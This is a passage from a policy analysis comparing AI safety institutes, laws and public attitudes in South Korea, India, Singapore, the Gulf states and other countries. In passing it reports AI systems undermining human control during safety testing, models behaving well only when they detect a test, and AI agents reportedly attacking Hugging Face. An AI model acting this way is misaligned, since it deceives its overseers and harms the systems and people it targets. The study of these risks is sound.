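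### What the AI Basic Act requires

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Lee (2026), in *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, lists some of the scandals that preceded the law. In 2021 a company suspended its chatbot, Iluda, within two weeks of launch because of abusive language, and in 2024 Telegram users used AI to make sexual images, mostly of underage girls. The Act's rules on labelling AI-generated content address concerns like these. It also has stricter rules for "high-impact" uses such as loan decisions, and separate rules for the most capable systems.

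According to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, the criteria for this last group are that a system:

- took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train;
- uses state-of-the-art technology;
- could have a broad impact on people's fundamental rights.

The threshold is ten times the EU's. By the rule of thumb used for the EU's AI Act, a model with 500 billion parameters and 35 trillion tokens of training data would just cross it:

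6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (3.5 × 10¹³) = 1.05 × 10²⁶.

Operators of such systems have to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) adds that they may also have to protect users and report to the science ministry. The Act doesn't require them to get the ministry's approval before releasing a model.

A company might also avoid the Act by using a model only internally. In *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*, 김 (2026) reports the lawyer Kang Ji-won's point that a bank could screen loans with its own AI and argue that it doesn't "provide" AI to anyone. Kang wants the government to rule out this interpretation. If it doesn't, a laboratory that used a dangerous model only for its own research could make the same argument.

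### Light enforcement

For at least the first year, the ministry is putting off investigations and fines except in cases of serious harm, such as deaths or human rights violations. Even after that, the maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000. The ministry can also order a company to correct or suspend a service, which would hurt the company far more, but a large company that ignored the order would risk only a fine smaller than many engineers' monthly pay.

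Many of the questions companies ask about South Korea's AI Basic Act concern labels and other transparency duties. By late September 2026, the Act's help desk had received 461 online enquiries, 212 of them on this subject (조, 2026, *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전*). This is unsurprising, because thousands of firms generate text or images and very few train frontier models.

Between late June and early August 2026, members of South Korea's parliament proposed nine amendments to the AI Basic Act, 안 (2026) reports in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*. One, from the conservative opposition, would let the state designate and manage models that threaten national security or public safety. Another, from the ruling party, would make companies set limits on what their AI agents may do. Others would relax the rules on labelling AI-generated content.

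South Korea's AI Safety Institute opened in November 2024 inside a state research institute for electronics and telecommunications. It studies and tests AI risks but isn't a regulator. The science ministry's plans for 2027 include more than 6 trillion won for AI performance and infrastructure and less than 30 billion won (about $20 million) for safety and trust, a ratio of 224 to 1, according to 박 (2026), in *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차*. Some gap is expected because computer chips cost more than safety researchers, but the price of chips alone doesn't easily explain one this large.

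### Hope and safety institutions together

| | Japan | South Korea |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More benefits than drawbacks, 2026 | 50% | 67% |
| Mainly concerned about AI, 2025 | 28% | 16% |
| Safety institute opened | February 2024 | November 2024 |
| Legal duties for the most capable systems | None in the AI law | Risk management and reporting |
| Maximum fine under the AI law | None | 30 million won |

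South Korea has a more optimistic public than Japan but a stricter AI law, which puts duties on frontier AI. This is the opposite of what we would expect if optimism made countries careless. Public enthusiasm doesn't explain Japan's lighter law either, since Japan's government was trying to create that enthusiasm.

South Korea's optimism may have helped the Act pass. Lee reports that lawmakers describe 80–90% of it as promotion rather than restriction, so they could vote for safety duties as part of a plan to build the industry. In a country where fewer people believed in that plan, the Act's supporters might have had to defend the duties separately.

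Diplomacy probably explains the two countries' AI safety institutes better than public mood does. Japan announced its institute in December 2023, a month after the Bletchley summit and at the end of its year chairing the G7. South Korea opened its own six months after co-hosting the next summit, in Seoul. Neither government had to slow down a national company to set up its institute.

South Korea's ministry may soon have to enforce the Act's safety duties on a project it funded itself. The country is paying for a national model that it hopes will rival the world's best, and such a model could cross the Act's threshold. France turned against EU rules for large models once it had Mistral to protect, so applying the law to a Korean champion would be stronger evidence of South Korea's commitment to AI safety.

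## India, Singapore and the Gulf states

South Korean officials treat AI as a way to catch up with the countries ahead of them. Officials in India, Singapore and the Gulf also connect AI with national development, but their aims differ. India's government hopes to bring services to people who have never had them. Singapore is already rich, and its government wants the country to stay useful to much larger ones. The rulers of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia want new industries that reduce their dependence on oil.

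### Inclusion through technology

India's leaders have long seen technology as a way out of poverty. Jawaharlal Nehru, the first prime minister, called big dams the temples of a new age, and since 1976 the constitution has told citizens to develop a "scientific temper". The present form of this belief comes from three programmes:

- **Aadhaar** (2009) gives residents a 12-digit number linked to their fingerprints and eye scans, so that people without papers can prove who they are.
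- **Jan Dhan** (2014) offers basic bank accounts with no minimum balance.
- **The Unified Payments Interface** (2016) lets people send money between banks instantly by phone.

With India's digital identity and payment systems, a widow in a village can open a bank account with her fingerprint, receive her pension without an official taking a cut, and buy vegetables by scanning a code. In World Bank surveys, the share of Indian adults with an account rose from 35% in 2011 to about 80% in 2017.

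Indian officials hope AI will let a farmer who can't read describe a sick crop aloud in her own language and get advice. S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at the IT ministry, said in a speech quoted by the Atlantic Council that AI was probably the last chance for countries like India to become rich "before they grow old".

Indians have also seen the digital programmes go wrong. Fingerprint readers often fail on the worn hands of manual labourers. In 2017 an 11-year-old girl in Jharkhand died after her family lost its food rations because its ration card wasn't linked to Aadhaar. Her mother said she had starved, while officials blamed malaria. Indian debates about technology have therefore often been about exclusion and privacy. These are serious dangers, but an official who sees AI as the next payment system has little reason to think about losing control of it, because a payment system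 can't resist being switched off. This fits the idea that alarm about AI depends on expecting it to become very powerful.

### From safety to impact

In February 2026 New Delhi hosted the fourth summit in the series that began at Bletchley Park, and India named it the AI Impact Summit. Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026), in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, counted 15 references to "AI safety" in the Bletchley declaration, 14 in Seoul's, six in Paris's and none in Delhi's, which referred to "secure and trusted AI" instead.

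Counting a phrase is a crude measure, because governments can discuss the same danger under another name. But the purpose of the text had changed too. The declaration called secure AI "foundational to building trust and maximizing societal and economic benefits", as quoted in Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). Its reason for making AI secure was that people would then use it.

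The companies' promises changed in the same way. In Seoul, 16 companies had agreed to define how much risk would be too much. In Delhi, 13 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and India's Sarvam AI, agreed to publish anonymised data on how people use their systems and to test them in more languages and cultures. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) calls these "a pair of safety commitments", which overstates how much they concern safety. Testing in more languages does have some safety value, since a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in a language its developers tested less.

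The declaration eventually gained the support of 92 countries, including Britain and the United States, which had both refused to sign in Paris. Singh and colleagues rightly treat this as a diplomatic success for India, though the text was easy to sign because it committed governments to nothing. Brookings' *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit* describes Delhi as a continuation of Paris, with a clear move away from safety and towards promoting national companies. The hosts also had to appeal to investors, and the summit produced more than $200 billion in investment announcements.

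India's 2026 AI summit still gave some attention to safety. According to Sunil Abraham's *India AI Impact Summit 2026*, the computer scientist Balaraman Ravindran led a working group on "Safe and Trusted AI" with partners from Brazil and Japan. The group proposed a shared collection of AI testing tools that countries without their own laboratories could use.

In Transformer's *India's AI summit is trying to do too much*, Abhishek Singh, one of the summit's lead organisers, defended its new emphasis. He accepted that the risks were real but said "over the last two years, the worst has not come true". This is weak evidence, because if the chance of a catastrophe were 10% a year, two years would still pass without one 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9). OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face five months after the summit.

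### Is catastrophic risk a rich-country concern?

Indian writers had made similar arguments before. When India was considering a safety institute, a commentator for the Carnegie Endowment (2024) kept hearing people ask whether the government wanted one only because "the West" did. Kumar, at a Delhi research institute, wrote in *Beyond Safety* that the summit "unshackles the fears perpetuated in terms of safety". The Goan's *India AI Impact Summit and rise of development-first AI* (2026) contrasts India's approach with Bletchley's "existential caution" and focus on voluntary commitments from a small group of companies. *The Global South can shape AI in practical terms*, an essay on the OECD's AI website, says that talk of extinction often overshadows more immediate problems.

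These complaints have good reasons behind them. A medical chatbot helps a patient with no doctor nearby more than it helps a patient in London, so delay hurts India more. Existing models could provide most of that benefit, though, and a pause on more powerful ones wouldn't take them away. A stronger reason is the fear that countries ahead in AI will write rules that keep others behind. That fear is reasonable, since American export controls have already cut foreigners off from some models.

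Some Indians reject the choice between development and safety. Urvashi Aneja, founder of the research group Digital Futures Lab, helped launch a Global South network for AI safety research at the summit. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* records that Abhishek Singh also spoke at the launch. Voice&Data's *India summit shifts AI safety concerns from ethics to law* reports that at another event, Nicolas Miailhe of AI Safety Connect argued that India faces both immediate harms, such as misinformation, and the risks of a race to superintelligence.

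Brookings' *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries* adds that risks will probably fall hardest on countries with the fewest resources to absorb a shock. A cyberattack on hospitals, for example, does more damage where there are few spare beds. Extinction would kill everyone, and nearly one in five of the dead would be Indian. Yet India has no company at the frontier of AI, so it would get little of the profit from taking the risk. India would also lose little from strict testing of American and Chinese models, provided it could still use them afterwards.

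AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact* questions India's claim to speak for the "Global South". Countries as different as Brazil, Kenya and Indonesia don't share one set of interests, and some compete with India for investment and influence.

### The Indian institute and a more nervous public

India announced its AI Safety Institute in January 2025, at the same event where ministers promised researchers access to more than 18,000 AI chips. IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025) describes a "hub and spoke" design, in which universities and companies take on projects for a small centre. People the government consulted agreed that the institute shouldn't have regulatory powers, according to Mondaq's *India's AI Safety Institute*. The safety projects the government had listed for the Rajya Sabha (2024), the upper house of Parliament, included tools for explaining AI decisions and auditing algorithms.

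India's AI governance guidelines of November 2025 gave the institute a wider role in testing and standards. They listed loss of control among the risks, but also included the principle of "innovation over restraint". Lukmaan IAS's *India AI Governance Guidelines*, a summary for civil service candidates, explains that enforcement stays with existing regulators, such as the central bank. Tech Policy Press' *AI Safety Institutes Crop Up Around the World* objects that voluntary standards and an institute without power won't produce meaningful scrutiny. The objection is fair, though an Indian regulator would have limited power over a model that an American company trains in the United States.

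Meanwhile, nervousness about AI among the Indian public rose 14 points between 2024 and 2025. Concern about jobs is a more likely cause than the economy or inherited ideas, since India kept growing quickly and its belief in technology hadn't changed. India's IT and outsourcing companies employ more than five million people, many of them in coding and customer service, which AI does well. Official optimism evidently didn't prevent the worry, but there is no sign that it was about catastrophe.

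The behaviour of India's elite gives the dismissal hypothesis some support, because organisers used AI's benefits as a reason to give safety less attention. The by-product hypothesis fits better. India's leaders are hopeful because the country needs growth and they have seen digital services work, and transhumanist or accelerationist ideas had no visible influence.

### Singapore's trusted state

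Singapore's government started computerising the civil service in 1981 and launched its "Smart Nation" programme in 2014. Singaporeans have mostly seen such plans succeed. In 2025 survey data collected by Stanford HAI, 81% of Singaporeans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly. The global average was 54%, and the United States came last at 31%. Some Singaporeans may have answered cautiously, because the government restricts protests and can order people to correct online statements it considers false. But the main reason for their trust is probably the government's record of competence.

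Singapore's government has become one of the most active in AI safety, although a public that trusts the state to deal with AI could leave it free to do nothing. In 2024 it made an existing centre at Nanyang Technological University its AI safety institute (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). This was cheaper and quicker than starting a new body.

The institute's recent work focuses on failures that ordinary users might encounter. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a page on Singapore AISI's website, describes two of the institute's tests. In one, the Singaporean and South Korean institutes gave AI agents 12 realistic office and customer service tasks and checked whether they leaked private data. Some agents finished the task correctly but still mishandled the data, so checking only the final result would have missed the problem. In the other, participants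 from 14 countries tried to make AI applications leak data in English and regional languages, and found that protection across languages was inadequate.

### The Singapore Consensus

Singapore's best-known contribution to AI safety is *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025). To produce it, in April 2025 the country brought together more than 100 participants from 11 countries, including the United States and China. The organisers combined proposals from the international AI safety report, AI companies and academics into a draft, then revised it over several rounds of comments. The paper divides the research into three parts: assessing risks, building systems people can trust, and controlling systems once they are in use.

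The document assumes that rivals can share safety research. Suppose a Chinese laboratory finds a way to tell when a model is behaving well only because it knows it is being tested. An American laboratory could use the method without learning how to train a stronger model, and both countries would be safer. But some safety research, such as work that makes a model follow instructions more reliably, also makes the model a better product, so companies may keep it to themselves.

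Singapore held a second meeting in May 2026. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) lists contributors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba, Huawei, India's IT ministry and G42, the UAE's main AI company. Andrew Yao and Zhou Bowen, two leading figures in the Chinese debate, sat on the steering committee. The new version adds a fourth part, on helping society withstand attacks and accidents that prevention fails to stop. It also warns that AI systems' attempts to undermine human control are "now a major challenge to safety testing in practice".

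The Consensus isn't binding, and its contributors took part as individuals. Casper and Mindermann also admit that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. In those cases companies already knew enough, and more research wouldn't have helped unless something made them use it. Singapore has no general AI law that could require this, though it bans some specific uses, such as deepfakes of election candidates.

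Singapore's motives are partly commercial. The first *Singapore Consensus* says in its abstract that trust "helps people embrace AI with confidence" and avoids a backlash. The meeting's official website, SCAI, presents the meeting as support for the national AI strategy. As a small trading country, Singapore also gains from hosting meetings that both Americans and Chinese are willing to attend. These motives don't make the research less useful, and the 2026 agenda includes loss of control, which goes well beyond what companies need to know before buying AI products.

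Singapore is therefore strong evidence against the dismissal hypothesis at the institutional level. Its public is hopeful and its government promotes AI, yet the government also funds work on catastrophic risk. But Singapore, like India, has no leading AI company to slow down, so it hasn't had to choose between safety and a national champion. The by-product hypothesis explains its public mood well, because decades of growth and competent government have given people reason to be hopeful.

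### State-made utopias in the Gulf

Gulf rulers have promised a new kind of society as well as better services, which makes some of their projects techno-utopian in the full sense. In 2017 the UAE announced a plan to build a city on Mars within a century. In the same year Saudi Arabia's crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, announced NEOM, a $500 billion development in the desert. Its centrepiece is The Line, a planned car-free city for nine million people between two mirrored walls 170 kilometres long. By 2024 planners reportedly expected to finish only 2.4 kilometres of it by 2030.

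Saudi Arabia gave citizenship to a robot called Sophia at the conference where the crown prince presented NEOM. The transhumanist Ben Goertzel, who had been on the Extropian email list, was then chief scientist at the company that built the robot. The grant of citizenship was mostly publicity, and it doesn't show that Goertzel's ideas influenced Saudi policy.

The fear of falling behind, also present in China, matters more. Omar Al Olama, whom the UAE appointed in 2017 as the world's first minister for AI, has argued that the Middle East lost its lead in learning after Ottoman rulers restricted the printing press. He concludes that regulating a new technology too early can set a region back centuries. Historians disagree about how strict the Ottoman restrictions were.

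The UAE has since put AI at the centre of government. Its strategy aims to add 335 billion dirhams (about $91 billion) to the economy by 2031, according to Morgan Lewis' *UAE Establishes Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data* (2026). According to Directors' Institute's *AI, Data & Governance*, an AI system became an advisory member of the Cabinet in January 2026. The government also wants AI to help keep laws constantly up to date. Pinsent Masons' *UAE explores AI-assisted law making and ‘dynamic’ regulatory regime* warns that this could make the rules for businesses change more often.

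Saudi Arabia created its data and AI authority, SDAIA, in 2019. In 2025 its sovereign wealth fund launched an AI company, Humain, with the crown prince as chairman. Saudi Arabia and the UAE both want to sell computing power to the world. *A Strategic AI Safety Imperative* (2025), a brief from the Mohammed Bin Rashid School of Government (MBRSG) in Dubai, claims that data centres in Abu Dhabi could serve people within 2,000 miles, nearly half the world's population.

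### Safety rules in the Gulf

The UAE has many AI rules, but most of them are either voluntary or about the government's own use of AI:

- A charter from 2024 sets out 12 ethical principles, including safety and human oversight. Latham &amp; Watkins describes it as non-binding.
- A laboratory run by the state's Cyber Security Council and private partners will test AI systems for security and safety before government bodies and others use them, according to Captain Compliance's *The UAE Just Launched One of the World’s First National AI Certification*.
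- A federal authority announced in June 2026 combines AI policy, data and digital government. Morgan Lewis doesn't include the testing of frontier models among its duties.
- A decree-law announced on 8 December 2026 lets federal bodies use AI in their decisions but forbids it to exercise their discretionary powers. Al Amir (2026), in *UAE issues landmark law regulating AI use in federal entities*, reports that officials must assess the risks and tell people when AI played a substantial part in a decision about them.

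The newest law helps people when a machine misjudges their benefits claims. But Al Bayan (2026), a Dubai newspaper, notes that the law doesn't cover private companies or the free zones, which are business areas with their own rules. Enforcement may also be slow. The UAE passed a personal data law in 2021, but by June 2026 it still hadn't issued the regulations companies need to apply that law.

Saudi Arabia relies on ethical principles and a data protection law to govern AI. The Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA) enforces that law while also promoting the AI industry, so it has a reason to be lenient with companies it wants to attract.

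The dangers of frontier AI get some attention in the UAE. G42 and a state research institute in Abu Dhabi signed the Seoul commitments in 2024. A year later, MBRSG's brief proposed a national safety institute. One of its main arguments was that the United States would supply advanced chips only in return for binding promises to keep them from unauthorised users. In November 2026 the UAE signed the American-led San Francisco Declaration, which aims to stop the unauthorised transfer or misuse of sensitive technology (Combs, 2026, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*). Chip security is the safety measure with the clearest benefit for the UAE, because the supply of chips to its data centres depends on it.

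### What people can say

Gulf newspapers can criticise AI in general. *AI needs more than market forces to keep it safe* (2026), an editorial in Abu Dhabi's The National, called for multinational regulation a few days after the UAE signed the declaration. Criticising the state's own projects is much riskier. A 2021 UAE law makes it a crime to spread rumours online or publish material that harms the country's reputation. In 2020 Saudi security forces killed Abdul Rahim al-Huwaiti, who had posted videos refusing to leave his home to make way for NEOM. The authorities said he had fired first. Courts later sentenced three members of his tribe to death.

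Gulf surveys on AI are hard to interpret. Stanford HAI reports that more than 60% of respondents in the UAE expected AI to create more jobs than it destroys. But nearly nine in ten UAE residents are foreigners, who didn't inherit their views on AI from Emirati culture. Many of them need a job to keep their visa, which gives them a reason to be careful about how they answer surveys. People who moved to Dubai for better pay may also be more optimistic than those who stayed at home.

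The Gulf states fit the by-product hypothesis best, since money and state messaging can explain most of the visible optimism. They also fit the dismissal hypothesis, because leaders with utopian plans have put few limits on private AI companies. The common-root hypothesis fits less well, because Gulf leaders expect AI to transform society but rarely warn in public that people could lose control of it. Some may be more worried in private, and an adviser who thought a technology the ruler favours could end in disaster would have good reason not to say so publicly.

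## Does national optimism predict safety institutions?

The UAE is openly optimistic about AI and puts few limits on private AI companies, as the dismissal hypothesis predicts. South Korea is also optimistic, but its law puts safety duties on the most powerful systems. The table below compares twelve countries to show whether either case is typical.

The share who see more benefits than drawbacks comes from Ipsos' 2026 survey, and the share who are mainly concerned comes from the 2025 Pew survey by Poushter and colleagues. The share who trust their own government to regulate AI responsibly comes from Ipsos' 2025 survey, as reproduced by Stanford HAI. A dash marks a missing figure.

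| Country | More benefits than drawbacks | Mainly concerned | Trust own government | Safety institute and its role | Binding rules on frontier AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| China | 85% | – | – | CnAISDA (2025): network of existing bodies | None on frontier safety |
| India | 80% | 19% | 65% | AI Safety Institute (2025): research | None |
| South Korea | 67% | 16% | 46% | AI Safety Institute (2024): research and testing | Risk management and reporting |
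| Japan | 50% | 28% | 32% | AI Safety Institute (2024): guidance | None |
| Britain | 38% | 39% | 39% | AI Security Institute (2023): tests models if companies agree | None |
| United States | 38% | 50% | 31% | CAISSI (2023): tests models if companies agree | No federal law |
| Canada | 34% | 45% | 40% | AI Safety Institute (2024): research | None |
| Singapore | – | – | 81% | AI Safety Institute (2024): research and testing | None |
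| Germany | – | 29% | 49% | AI Security Institute (planned, 2026): powers undecided | EU AI Act |
| France | – | 35% | 42% | INESIA (2025): network of existing bodies | EU AI Act |
| Australia | – | 49% | 46% | AI Safety Institute (announced 2025): research and testing | None |
| UAE | – | – | – | None for frontier AI | None |

Optimism doesn't predict whether a country has a safety institute. Of the seven countries with an Ipsos figure, China is the most optimistic and Canada the least, and both have institutes. Optimism doesn't predict binding rules either. Of those seven, only South Korea, the third most optimistic, puts national legal duties on frontier AI. The United States, Australia and Canada have the most worried publics in the table, but none has such a national law, though California passed a state law in 2025 that makes the largest developers publish their safety plans.

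Public demand for regulation doesn't predict safety institutions any better. In a survey by Ipsos and Google, which Stanford HAI also reports, people chose between advancing science and medicine through AI and protecting industries through regulation. In South Korea 70% chose the advances, while in India 54% chose regulation. Yet of the two countries, only South Korea has the law. Because the regulation option was about protecting industries, the survey only loosely measures how much people want protection from dangerous AI.

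### What the institutes can do

The institutes have very different budgets. Britain's has £66 million a year, Canada's government promised its institute C$50 million over five years, and China's association has no apparent budget of its own.

None of these institutes can stop a company from releasing a model. As a result, Wählisch (2026) writes in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*, the British institute has a reason not to criticise companies too harshly, because it cannot do useful work without their models. Companies can also mention government testing in their own reports without disclosing what the testers found. Wählisch wants Germany to decide in advance which authority can demand a fix when its new institute finds a serious danger.

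Britain's institute also depends on the American government. In September 2026 the White House asked leading American companies to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that access resumed after 17 days. Even a large budget can't replace a legal right to see the models, and a British law would have limited force over a company that keeps an unreleased model in California.

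The United States could obtain that access more easily than anyone, but its centre is weak. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), its third name. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) calls it tiny and reports that it has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that the centre's officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, although the centre is supposed to be an independent division of the Commerce Department.

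American testing is also voluntary. In June 2026 a presidential order asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). The White House finished a testing framework in August but didn't publish it, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026), so outsiders can't tell what a model has to do to pass or whether it can fail.

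In both Britain and the United States, 38% of people see more benefits than drawbacks in AI. Americans are more worried about it, and the United States has far more AI companies to test, yet its safety institute is weaker than Britain's. The difference has more to do with who was in government and whom they listened to than with public attitudes.

### The international network

An international network of AI safety institutes started in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. Their publics include some of the most worried about AI in Pew's survey, as well as the least worried, South Korea's.

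The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists neither China nor India as a member of the network. Both countries announced their institutes after the network began, but that doesn't explain why they were still outside it in July 2026. India even hosted a summit at which members planned to continue their discussions. China's absence matters more, because many of the best open models are Chinese and people can run them anywhere.

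In December 2025 the network's members dropped "safety" from its name and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the UK government says the change reflects long-term priorities and the pace of AI development, and that Britain took over as coordinator. The American government had removed the same word from the name of its centre six months earlier, so the network's new name probably also made it easier for the United States to stay. Two months after the network's renaming, NIST (2026), the American standards agency that houses the centre, promised to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network.

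The network's current work is narrow but useful. In July 2026 its members met in Seoul and completed their first guidance for independent evaluators. Two institutes testing whether the same model can break into a computer could easily reach opposite conclusions if one gives it a single attempt and the other gives it a hundred attempts and better tools. The guidance therefore covers how to choose a test, record its settings, score the answers and get the model to perform as well as it can.

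Individual members have worked on related problems. Singapore's institute wrote about testing a whole product instead of the model alone. Canada's considered how much evaluators can publish without helping someone build a weapon, and France's considered what to test first when money and time are short. The network plans to write guidance next, with a focus on AI agents. None of this binds companies, but a regulator would need agreed tests before setting a legal standard.

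### The Seoul commitments

Company promises offer another way to compare countries. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, whose text and signatories appear in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* summarises what they promised:

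- to assess a system's risks at every stage of its life;
- to set thresholds above which a severe risk would be unacceptable;
- to explain how they would keep risks below those thresholds;
- not to develop or release a system if they couldn't reduce its risks enough.

They also promised to publish safety frameworks that explain all this, as Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* reports. Four more companies signed later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve companies with published frameworks, and METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* names the signatories without one. Sorted by home country, the twenty companies look like this:

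| Home country | Signed | Published a framework | Signatories without one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 11 | 9 | IBM, Inflection AI |
| China | 3 | 0 | 01.AI, MiniMax, Zhipu |
| South Korea | 2 | 1 | Samsung |
| UAE | 2 | 1 | Technology Innovation Institute |
| Canada | 1 | 1 | – |
| France | 1 | 0 | Mistral |

IBM has summarised its general AI rules and Samsung has published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, but METR doesn't count either among the twelve. METR's lists are undated, so some of the other companies may have published frameworks since they were compiled.

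The dismissal hypothesis doesn't consistently predict which signatories published a framework. Nine of the eleven American signatories did, compared with three of the nine from elsewhere, which appears to fit the hypothesis, since Americans are worried about AI and the Chinese public is hopeful. But South Korea's Naver published a framework and France's Mistral didn't, even though South Koreans are more hopeful about AI than the French.

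The companies' circumstances explain more than national optimism does. Most of the leading developers are American, and they face the most questions from governments, customers and their own staff. G42 depends on American chips, so it has a reason to reassure the US government. Zhipu and MiniMax have less to gain from a safety document written for foreign governments. A Chinese regulator is also more likely to punish them for forbidden content than for a missing risk threshold.

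Publishing a framework is also different from being careful. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, delayed releasing a model's weights in August 2026 on safety grounds, though METR lists it as having no framework. A company with a framework can set its thresholds so high that it never has to stop. There are no penalties for breaking the commitments, and voluntary checks between companies have been hard to arrange. *AISN #82* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models.

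### Income and economic hopes

If optimism has so little to do with institutions, it may depend on national income instead. The most optimistic populations are often in poorer countries.

Poushter and colleagues found a very strong correlation (0.81, where 1 would be a perfect match) between national income per person and the share of people who had heard a lot about AI, not the share who were worried about it. In Kenya (income per person about $2,200), 12% had heard a lot about AI, compared with 47% in the United States (about $86,000).

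Income has a much weaker link with feelings about AI. In the 16 high-income countries Pew surveyed in 2025, the median share of people who were mainly concerned was 36%, compared with 31% in the nine middle-income countries. Counting only people who gave an answer narrows the gap to less than four points. The median shares who were mainly excited were 15.5% and 16%. South Korea and Israel are rich and among the least worried, while Brazil is poorer and among the most worried.

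In Pew's 2026 survey, which focused more on jobs, concern did rise with income, perhaps because people with well-paid office work feel they have more to lose. Income probably matters more for fears about jobs than for overall feelings about AI.

Expected economic benefits look like a better explanation, but expecting AI to help the economy is already a form of optimism about AI. In its 2025 survey, Ipsos found that the countries most excited about AI, such as Thailand, Indonesia and Malaysia, tended to be those where most people thought it would help their economy. This correlation doesn't show what causes either attitude. A better test would be to ask people how they think the economy is doing before asking them anything about AI.

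### Trust in government

People tend to be less worried about AI in countries where more people trust their government to regulate it. Across Pew's 25 countries, the correlation between that trust and the share who are mainly concerned is about −0.51, so trust accounts for roughly a quarter of the variation in concern. But the result depends heavily on India, which has the highest trust (89%) and little concern, and Greece, which has the lowest trust (22%) and a lot of concern. Without those two, the correlation weakens to −0.35, which could plausibly be due to chance in a group of 23 countries.

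Differences between people in the same country are stronger evidence than differences between countries, because national wealth or history can't explain them. In 19 of the 25 countries, Pew found that people who were mainly excited about AI were more likely to trust their country to regulate it than people who were mainly concerned. In Greece, 51% of excited people trusted their country to do so, compared with 16% of concerned people.

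It still isn't clear whether people relax about AI because they trust the authorities, or think the authorities are doing well because they like AI. Politics could also affect both attitudes. In most of the countries Pew surveyed, supporters of the governing party had more trust in their country's ability to regulate AI, and they may also have more faith in whatever the government promotes.

Trust in government on AI is hard to measure reliably. In Argentina, 61% trusted the government on AI in Ipsos' survey, but only 33% trusted their country to regulate it in Pew's. In Germany, the figures were 49% in Ipsos' survey and 70% in Pew's. The two organisations used different wording and reached different people, but which country appears more trusting depends on the survey a researcher uses.

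Trust is also a poor predictor of safety institutions. Singapore has the most trusting public in Ipsos' survey and an active safety institute. The United States and Japan have the two least trusting publics, and neither has a national law on frontier AI safety.

### Industry, rivalry and summits

A government with a large AI industry has companies to test, but also a reason to protect them. The United States and China have by far the strongest AI companies, and neither has binding national rules on frontier safety. France also turned against EU rules once it had Mistral. But Australia and Singapore have no such rules either, even though they have no comparable national champion, so protecting an industry can't be the whole explanation. Governments may also see little point in regulating companies that are mostly in other countries.

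Rivalry between the United States and China explains why both governments refuse to slow AI development alone. It also affects how they use their safety institutes, since the White House put American reviews ahead of an ally's. It explains less about why Japan and Canada haven't passed rules for frontier AI either, since neither is leading the race.

The timing of AI summits is the best guide to when countries set up their safety institutes. The four main hosts, Britain, South Korea, France and India, each announced or opened one within about a year of their summit, regardless of public attitudes to AI. The United States announced its own in the week of the Bletchley summit, and China launched its association alongside the Paris summit. Hosts need something to announce, and an institute without legal powers costs little and provokes little opposition. But governments may have offered to host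 because they already cared about AI, in which case the summits did less to cause the institutes.

Germany is an exception because it hasn't hosted one of these summits. Its National Security Council decided in June 2026 to create an institute, and Wählisch reports that the issue had gained attention during a public debate about whether attackers could use Anthropic's Mythos model against the financial system. Summits also don't explain how much power an institute gets. The EU's and South Korea's legislatures passed the two laws in the table that put duties on frontier AI, and neither law began as a summit promise.

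### Why twelve countries are too few

Twelve countries are too few to compare all these explanations reliably in one statistical model. With a sample that small, a correlation has to reach about 0.58 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so the analysis would usually miss a cause with a moderate effect.

Testing many explanations creates the opposite problem. If someone tests six unrelated, false explanations at the 5% level, there is about a 26% chance that at least one will pass by luck (1 − 0.95⁶). The explanations here are also related. Britain, Canada and the United States share wealth, a language, low trust and a lot of news about AI, so any of these could explain a difference between them and India.

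The countries also influence one another. Other governments copied Britain's institute, often with British help. France and Germany share the same EU law, so they count as one case of binding rules. The table therefore contains only two separate laws on frontier AI, South Korea's and the EU's, which are too few to identify a cause statistically.

Comparing more countries would help a little, but few of them build frontier AI, so most have never had to choose between safety and a leading company of their own. The choices of the United States and China matter most, and two countries are too few to establish a pattern.

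### Changes within each country

Following one country over time avoids part of this problem, because its history, religion and language stay much the same from one year to the next. If public mood shaped institutions, a country's safeguards should become stronger after its people become more worried. In several countries they didn't:

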